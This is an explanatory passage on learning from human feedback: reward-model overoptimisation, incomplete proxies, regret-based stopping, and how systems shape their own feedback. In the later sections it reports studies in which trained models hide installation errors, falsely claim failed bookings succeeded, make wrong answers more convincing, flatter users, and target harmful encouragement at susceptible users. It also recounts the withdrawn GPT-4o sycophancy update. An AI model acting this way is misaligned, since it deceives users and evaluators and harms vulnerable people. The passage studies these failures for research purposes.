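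An unusual reply does less harm when the user sees it next to her usual one, because she can always take the usual one and loses only the time it takes to read both. This works less well for long reports, which take time to compare, and for medical advice, where she may not be able to tell that the unusual reply is dangerous.

Developers can also have exploratory replies judged by paid raters instead of users, or by an AI judge, as in the tests of XPO and SELM. Raters can find a style that most people like, but they can't learn what a particular student prefers. An AI judge spares people the bad replies, but its scores are least certain for replies unlike those it was trained on, and exploration produces more of these. The search may also find replies that win approval by misleading whoever judges them.

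## Optimising an incomplete model of the user, and knowing when to stop

A search can also go wrong without misleading anyone, by finding the rare options that a mostly accurate model of the user overrates.

This example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A chatbot gives a clear answer 49 per cent of the time, a vague answer 49 per cent of the time and confident nonsense the other 2 per cent. These are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to users. The reward model overvalues a confident tone, so it scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. If raters compared random pairs of different answers and always picked the better one, the reward model's scores would match their choices 92 per cent of the time, because nonsense rarely comes up.

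Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model:

| λ | Share of nonsense | Average score | Average worth to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Some training helps, because the reward model correctly ranks clear answers above vague ones. With a weak penalty, most answers become nonsense. The average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the score will not notice that the answers have become worse.

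### Values the model leaves out

A model can also be right about everything it measures but leave out something the user cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a program optimises such a model as a proxy for the user's true utility.

In their example, the designer of a recommender system values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

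| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises true utility from 16 to 20 and then lowers it again. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.1 but lowers the designer's true utility by almost 2. True utility falls no further, because pushing diversity below zero would free no more space.

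Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases in which cutting an omitted value always frees resources. It assumes the following:

1. The user wants more of every attribute, but each uses up a limited resource.
2. The proxy rises with the attributes it includes and ignores at least one other.
3. The program pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
4. Moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the user.

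Then, for any level of utility, however low, the program ends up below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

To see why, take the state with the highest proxy score among those still acceptable to the user. The program can raise the score further by cutting the omitted attribute a little more and using the freed resources for an attribute in the proxy. The new state must be unacceptable, because it scores higher than every acceptable state. A program that keeps raising the score must therefore eventually leave the acceptable states permanently. The fourth assumption is also necessary. Without it, a program can raise some incomplete proxy to its limit while the user's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

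The loss is therefore limited when a tool picks from a fixed list of flats, because no attribute can fall below its lowest level on the list.

### When repeated updating prevents the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer cannot reliably avoid the loss just by changing the proxy as she sees what the system does. A wasteful system might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before she can react. If she has to guard against that, her best choice is to switch the system off immediately.

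They get a better result by assuming that the program is efficient, so that it cuts an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to raise the proxy. The designer must also put the right attributes in the proxy. These are the ones with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility she gains from an attribute per unit of resource it uses:

sensitivity = (change in utility) / (change in resources used).

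In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so her proxy is the right one. As long as the program makes only small changes between her updates, any change that raises the proxy then also raises true utility. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and she should stop.

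This guarantee can stop applying well before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 1 and well-being is at 9.8. A proxy that can include only two attributes must leave out one of the three equally sensitive ones, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, even though utility is 12.8 out of a possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose giving the program the most and least sensitive attributes to optimise while it holds all the others fixed. If each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources, repeating this leads to the best possible state.

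These results depend on the person knowing which attributes matter most to her at each moment, including any the system has not mentioned, and noticing changes in them before they go too far. The laptop shopper who never thought about weight would not have put it in the proxy. In the last method, the program also has to leave unmentioned attributes unchanged, which is difficult if nobody has listed them.

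A proxy that omits nothing can still reward a means as if it were an end. Suppose a goal is worth 100 points and takes 1,000 steps to reach, so pursuing it repeatedly earns 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each step spent at a halfway stage that is worth nothing in itself, the program will stay there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small error of this type can cause severe misalignment.

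If nobody updates the objective, the remaining protection is to limit how well the program can pursue it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI system to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about her preferences. Random behaviour is safe under these conditions. For example, a coding agent that made random changes to a power grid's software would be unlikely to cause a disaster, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

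Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Their argument applies to settings where optimising an arbitrary objective would be far worse than acting at random. That condition is plausible for a system that can transform its surroundings, but not for one that recommends cameras.

### How far to optimise a reward model

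Chatbot developers face a version of this problem when deciding how long to train against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels.

The researchers then optimised replies against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to generate n replies and keep the one with the highest score. They measured the distance d from the starting chatbot as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gold score followed these formulas:

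best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. With the best-of-n method, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the reward models were barely better than chance.

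Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. If errors are independent of quality and vary as much as quality does, half of any rise in the score reflects better quality, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies that are unlike the training data. For example, if longer replies were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer replies higher even when the extra words are no longer useful.

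In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping training early and did not improve the trade-off, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such limits cap the possible gain because they cannot distinguish real improvement from exploitation of the reward model's errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead proposes a reward model that represents its own uncertainty, which the usual single score does not show.

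*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, show the same pattern and fit the same formula as reinforcement learning. Collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model helps, but in the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the gains began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

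The most useful recent advance connects the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model

gain in true quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among replies, and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given request. The formula resembles the one for picking the best of many random draws, where each further improvement requires many more draws. If p = 1, the ceiling is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing K beyond about 13 doesn't raise the ceiling, but it leaves more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

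Aouad and colleagues tested the link by training reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √log M explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best achievable score. It still fitted well when they randomly reversed about a third of the labels, with close comparisons more likely to be reversed. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

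The judge in these tests was again a reward model, with 70 billion parameters, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that their experiments measured how far a reward model departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. A developer who stopped exactly at the peak could therefore still have optimised the wrong thing.

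### Minimising the largest possible regret

A system that chooses from a known list can be cautious in another way, by limiting how much the user could lose if its model is wrong. Suppose it has narrowed her utility function down to two possibilities:

| Option | Utility under function 1 | Utility under function 2 | Regret under function 1 | Regret under function 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
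| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here that is B, which is never the best option but leaves her with a regret of at most 3.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which is useful when the system has no good basis for them. But it also does not use them when they are available. If function 1 has a probability of 99 per cent, A has an expected utility of 9.9 and B has 7.0, yet minimax regret still picks B.

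The system can also use maximum regret to decide when to stop. It keeps asking questions until maximum regret falls below some limit, such as the burden of answering another question. With a limit of 3 it would recommend B immediately, but with a limit of 1 it would have to ask more. Low maximum regret is a stronger guarantee than the user finding nothing to correct, because it covers every option on the list. The guarantee holds only if her true utility function is still among the candidates.

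Suppose the system asks a question and her answer rules out function 2. The system switches to A, reports a maximum regret of 0 and stops. If the answer was a mistake and function 2 was correct, A is worth 2 to her and C would have been worth 9, so her true regret is 7. If the system had recommended B without asking the question, her regret would have been only 3.

Some recent methods are still vulnerable to this problem. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) helps a user choose from a database with a hundred or more attributes, and measures regret as a proportion of the best available utility. If the user's favourite house has a utility of 0.820 and the best one on her shortlist has 0.782, the regret ratio is 4.6 per cent.

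Their system shows the user a few options described by up to seven attributes. She picks one or says that none of these attributes matters to her, in which case the system discards them all. After finding the attributes that matter, it compares options until one is the best under every remaining utility function. It assumes that she cares about at most five attributes, and more than 80 per cent of the 30 people in their survey considered five or fewer. In their experiments on real data, the system needed fewer than 30 rounds under its default settings.

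The guarantee also requires the user's answers to be consistent and free of errors. Suppose a buyer is asked about seven attributes, overlooks street noise among them, and says that none matters. The system never asks about noise again and may certify a house on a busy road as her favourite. Her one mistaken answer produces the type of incomplete proxy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about. Liao and colleagues mention an earlier method by Chen and Wong that allows for random errors, but that method starts from a fixed list of attributes.

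### Allowing for mistaken answers

There are several ways to stop one mistake from deciding the result. In the example with A, B and C, suppose both functions are equally likely at first and the user's answer then favours function 1:

| Method | What it assumes about mistakes | Result after one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | There are none | A, with a reported regret of 0 |
| Use probabilities | They occur at a known rate, here 10% | A, with an expected regret of 0.7 |
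| Tolerate one inconsistency | There is at most one | B, with a maximum regret of 3 |
| Ask three times and follow the majority | They are independent and occur less than half the time | No choice yet |

The probabilistic method still chooses A, but it reports that she may lose something by it. If her second answer contradicts the first, the two functions become equally likely again and the system returns to B. The assumed error rate does not have to be exact, because following a single answer gives her less regret on average than choosing B as long as she errs less than 43 per cent of the time. But if she errs 30 per cent of the time, her expected regret is 2.1, three times what the system reports.

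A system that tolerates one inconsistency discards a function only after two answers contradict it. This preserves the minimax regret guarantee if the user makes at most one mistake, but it takes more questions. When there is only one question to repeat, the system follows the majority of three answers. If her mistakes are independent and occur 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and her expected regret falls to 0.2.

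None of this corrects a consistent bias. If a flattering photograph misled the user, she will probably give the same wrong answer all three times, and the system will choose A, which has a true regret of 7.

### Objectives written for other situations

An instruction can be correct when the user gives it and wrong later because circumstances have changed. Suppose an employee tells a travel program to book the cheapest direct flight. At the time, every direct flight leaves during the day and costs at least €200. Then an airline adds one at three in the morning for €160. If the program takes her instruction literally, it will book the new flight.

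Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a stated objective as evidence about what its author wanted in the situations she had in mind. The system considers many possible utility functions and gives more weight to those under which her objective would have produced good results in those situations. When she wrote the instruction, it would have led to the same bookings whether or not she minded night flights, so it is not evidence of whether she minds them.

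The program therefore keeps both possibilities. If she doesn't mind flying at night, the daytime flight wastes €40. If she would pay €150 to avoid it, the cheaper flight leaves her €110 worse off. Under minimax regret, the program chooses the daytime flight, though a program that can ask questions could check with her.

This method assumes that the author chose a reasonably good objective for the situations she considered, and that the system has a record of those situations. It offers little protection if she misjudged even those. The system must also have departure time among its features, or it will not recognise the night flight as different. If it treats too many situations as new, it will keep asking about things she has already settled.

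### Helping the user decide that she is finished

Even when the system is ready to stop, a user may want to know that she has not overlooked something better. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a tool designed to give users that assurance. In one application, a clinician plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. She might aim to cover more than 95 per cent of the tumour and refuse to go below 90 per cent. She might also set a similar target and limit for the dose to the bladder.

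The tool shows the user several plans, she adjusts one target or limit, and the tool updates its estimate of her preferences. It treats the numbers she enters as imprecise estimates of the bounds she wants, so one poorly chosen number does not permanently exclude a plan. This assumes her errors vary randomly around fixed ideal bounds.

To check for overlooked options, the tool slightly loosens one limit and searches for a plan that should do better on another objective. If a little more radiation to the bladder would allow much better coverage of the tumour, she can see that before deciding. Because the tool loosens one limit at a time, it could miss a better plan that requires loosening two at once.

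Chen and colleagues tested the tool with 21 people recruited online, who chose AI-generated photographs for magazine covers. The instructions specified how to balance realism against vivid colour. By the second round, the tool had shown participants significantly better options than methods that asked them to compare pairs or rank every option. Its advantage over ranking only some of the options was not significant. Participants trusted it more than any of the alternatives, but rated its mental effort higher, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the others.

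The researchers also measured confidence from behaviour, as

(round in which a good option first appeared) / (total number of rounds).

Someone who sees a good option in round 4 and stops after round 5 scores 0.8. In the main comparison, the tool did not score significantly higher than the other methods. After participants had used it four times, it scored significantly higher, with an average of 0.82, but they had not had the same practice with the other methods. A separate test gives better evidence that the check for overlooked options affects when people stop. The average score was significantly higher with the check (0.80) than without it (0.62).

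However, a high score does not mean that the person searched well. She scores 1 if she stops as soon as a good option appears, even if that takes until round 10. If it appears in round 1 and she spends four more rounds looking for something better, she scores only 0.2. The participants were also following an assigned goal, so the study cannot show whether people who felt confident had found what they themselves wanted.

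In another test, one expert used each method to plan treatment for three past patients, with a limit of 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues scored each plan against the one that clinicians had approved, which counted as 1. The tool averaged 1.11 and the other methods about 0.8. In one case, the expert found a plan that covered the tumour slightly better than the approved one and gave a lower dose to the bladder. But they weighted all six objectives equally in the score, which may not match how a clinician would weight them for a particular patient.

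## When the system influences the feedback it receives

A user who stops searching because she feels confident may have found what she wants, or the system may have made her confident without finding it. A system that learns from approval can gain it without serving the user well. It can hide a bad result, tell her what she likes to hear, or change what she wants to match what it provides. An experiment with human evaluators showed that training can make a system's wrong answers harder to spot. The evidence on flattery comes from simulated users and from a chatbot update that its developer withdrew, while the work on changing what people want is mostly theoretical.

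### Results the user cannot fully see

A user who asks an AI program to install software may judge the result from a log, and the program can keep error messages out of that log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to study feedback from people who see only part of what happened. The paper assumes that such a person forms a belief about the rest and judges the result by its expected value under that belief.

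Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to her, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure is worth −2 if she knows about it and −4 if she discovers it later. Installation succeeds half the time, and the log records each success. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the program hid a failure and a 75 per cent chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at −1.

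| What the program does | True average value | Average value as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF rewards the value the user sees, so it trains the program to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means scoring better by making the user overestimate the results. In this example, hiding errors would no longer improve the score if she thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than half the time.

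But suspicion can also lead to worse behaviour. Suppose another program normally reports only errors, so that an empty log could mean either success or no attempt. It can also write a long log of everything it does, which she dislikes reading, so a success is then worth only 5. If she thinks that an empty log means success just 20 per cent of the time, she values it at 1.2:

| What the program does | True average value | Average value as she sees it |
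|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports only errors | 2 | −0.4 |
| Installs and reports everything | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | 1.2 |

Training now favours the long log, although the short one would be better for her. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the program gives up real value to stop her underestimating its performance. They compare the program to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

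Trusting the program more would not help her, because no level of trust leads it to choose the short log. Once she thinks an empty log means success more than 25 per cent of the time, the program scores best by not trying.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers behaviour that looks best but isn't to behaviour that is best but doesn't look it. The proof rests on a simple identity:

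apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The behaviour that RLHF prefers has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the gap between the two is larger. The user must therefore either overestimate this behaviour more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees. It also covers training with DPO.

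The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the user knew exactly how the program behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. She would then know what an empty log meant. Real users rarely know the program that well, so a designer might instead give the learner a description of what the user can see and what she believes about the parts she can't.

This sometimes works. In the example with the long log, her answers are enough to recover what she values. In the example with hidden errors they aren't, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program suppressed errors. A learner can infer from her answers only the average value she places on the two kinds of success, so it could assign a huge value to success with errors suppressed and still fit every answer.

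Lang and colleagues tried both approaches on four versions of these examples, using a simulated user. The standard learner never found the best behaviour. A learner that knew the user's beliefs found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that small mistakes about the user's beliefs do little harm if her answers are otherwise sufficient. When they aren't, one option is to inspect some results in full.

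### Wrong answers that became more convincing

An evaluator with limited time is in a similar position even if nobody hides anything from her. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training exploits evaluators' limited time, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

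The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each group assessed outputs for 250 questions from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced which output. Nobody saw the same question twice.

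For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. A specialised one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots.

| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
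| Judgements that were wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models barely improved at the tasks. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the change. The evaluators also didn't try less hard, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people.

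The untrained reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, its program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

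The programming result is partly due to how Wen and colleagues set up the training. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose two simple tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. A model trained to pass simple tests will do well with evaluators who use them. The result for the general reward model is harder to dismiss, because it relied on a widely used source of human preferences.

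As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The reading task was hard to judge in three minutes. Even before the model's training, evaluators chose wrongly between two answers more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People with more time might better resist the trained model's arguments. The experiment also used small models (7 billion parameters), and evaluators judged only whether an output was correct. It does not show how often people misjudge a chatbot's reply to a question about their own lives.

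### When approval becomes the target

Even a user who can see everything may approve of a reply that is bad for her. Someone tempted to start using a drug again might like a chatbot that tells her to go ahead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on feedback from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations, labelled the best thumbs-up and the worst thumbs-down, and updated the model.

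| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking failed | Claim that it succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant short-term experience after taking it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

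The booking case is an example of deceptive inflation, because the user could not see that the booking had failed. In the other settings, the model earned approval by influencing the user's judgement or actions.

The model had already had safety training, and before the experiment it rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in another family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

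It may seem that a few susceptible users could not do much harm if everyone else disliked such replies. But a model that can tell users apart does not have to treat them all alike. Suppose their approval rates are these:

| Replies | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
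| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting the susceptible users gives the highest average. A developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain about one with a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in the therapy setting when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the first group and behave well with everyone else. It learned the same behaviour in a further test that omitted the statement that these users were gullible.

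Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

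Standard tests often missed the changes too. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user regardless of merit) were often no worse after training. When the model targeted only 2 per cent of users, its scores did not change. In the therapy setting, safety examples improved its scores but did little to improve its behaviour. A language model could recognise the harmful therapy and political replies in conversations like those in training, but it often missed the subtler behaviour in the other two settings.

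Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they describe their advice setting as unrealistic. They simulated all their users, partly because testing real ones could harm people. Their simulations show that a model trained on user approval can learn to target susceptible people, but they don't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

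A case with real users occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had trained the update on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that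 it did so in general.

This account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and it did not publish an experiment comparing the update with and without the new signal. It called its explanation an early assessment.

It is clearer why testing missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. A model that has learned to please people will do well on these measures, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault in the training signal.

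Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluations and user tests were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users come to regret a flattering reply, but it also rewards a system for changing users so that they are easier to satisfy.

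### When the interaction changes what the user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this danger with a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant's goal is her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her eat healthily. She then enjoys fast food without guilt and is content with the assistant, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

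In the usual model of a learning system, the user has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on her state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action then produces an outcome, and it may also change θ and therefore how she judges later outcomes.

In their main example, a system can show a viewer conspiracy videos. At first he strongly dislikes them and rates one at −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is always worth 0. Ten videos then have very different values depending on which of his preferences count:

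| | Original preferences | Preferences at each moment | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten conspiracy videos | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |
| No conspiracy videos | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will accept the initial loss if it plans for at least three videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. They prove a more general result for users whose preferences can change once, permanently. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward available afterwards is higher than the best available without it.

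Making systems plan less far ahead is not a reliable solution. It rules out slow forms of influence and gives the system less time to benefit from changing the user, but it can also hide the harm that influence does. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the user trust the site less tomorrow, and a system that plans only for today will keep using such headlines.

Judging everything by the user's original preferences does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, and hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one, ignoring his later misery.

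They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

| What the system optimises | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It may change the user to make her easier to satisfy |
| Preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Preferences at the start | It ignores later changes of mind |
| Preferences she would have had without the system | It cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
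| Preferences at each moment, without altering how they would have developed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Preferences for the next step only | It is less capable, and can still use clickbait |
| One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| Only what every version of her prefers to inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

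Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles optimising for the preferences people have at the end, because people judge a reply after reading it. Anything in the reply that persuades them can therefore raise its score.

The last option in the table is the most cautious. A language tutor could pass this test if the student would welcome the lessons both before and after taking them. In the conspiracy example, though, the viewer's earlier and later preferences disagree completely, so the system can only leave him alone.

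We also can't tell from the numbers which influence is bad. The same ratings could describe a listener who hates opera until she hears one, then loves it and is glad somebody took her. Carroll and colleagues say of their own example that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. A system therefore needs some way to judge which changes are legitimate, such as by whether it gave her new information or concealed it.

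Asking for a considered preference helps when influence depends on hiding the alternatives. The viewer could watch a careful rebuttal of the conspiracy videos before deciding what he wants. But the man who became a poet might stand by his ambition after thinking it over, and later reject it just as firmly. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will cover such cases, but they note that people often help each other acceptably without one.

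### Removing the reward for steering what the system learns

A narrower aim is to ensure that a learner gains nothing by influencing the feedback it learns from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its goal while acting on it. They compare it to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the goal suggested by whichever parent answers first. The reward for success is 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

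If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. To earn the most, she asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if, on average, the reward function that the agent learns is the same whatever it does:

Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h) has the same value for every policy π.

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, h is a possible history of what it does and sees, and R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions it might adopt after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The condition must also hold from any point partway through a history.

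An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that gives it less reward than an alternative under every possible goal. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. But under either goal alone, she would get 1 more by asking her father.

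Even an unriggable process can allow manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps them, there is a 50 per cent chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

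Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal is determined by facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Asking a parent meets this condition if both parents are certain to agree. The child doesn't know the answer in advance, but she can't change it by choosing whom to ask.

The researchers simulated the career example on a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and charged 0.1 for each step. The last column shows the average reward of an agent that always adopted the goal its mother would state, whether or not it asked anyone:

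| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward under the correct goal | Reward for the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
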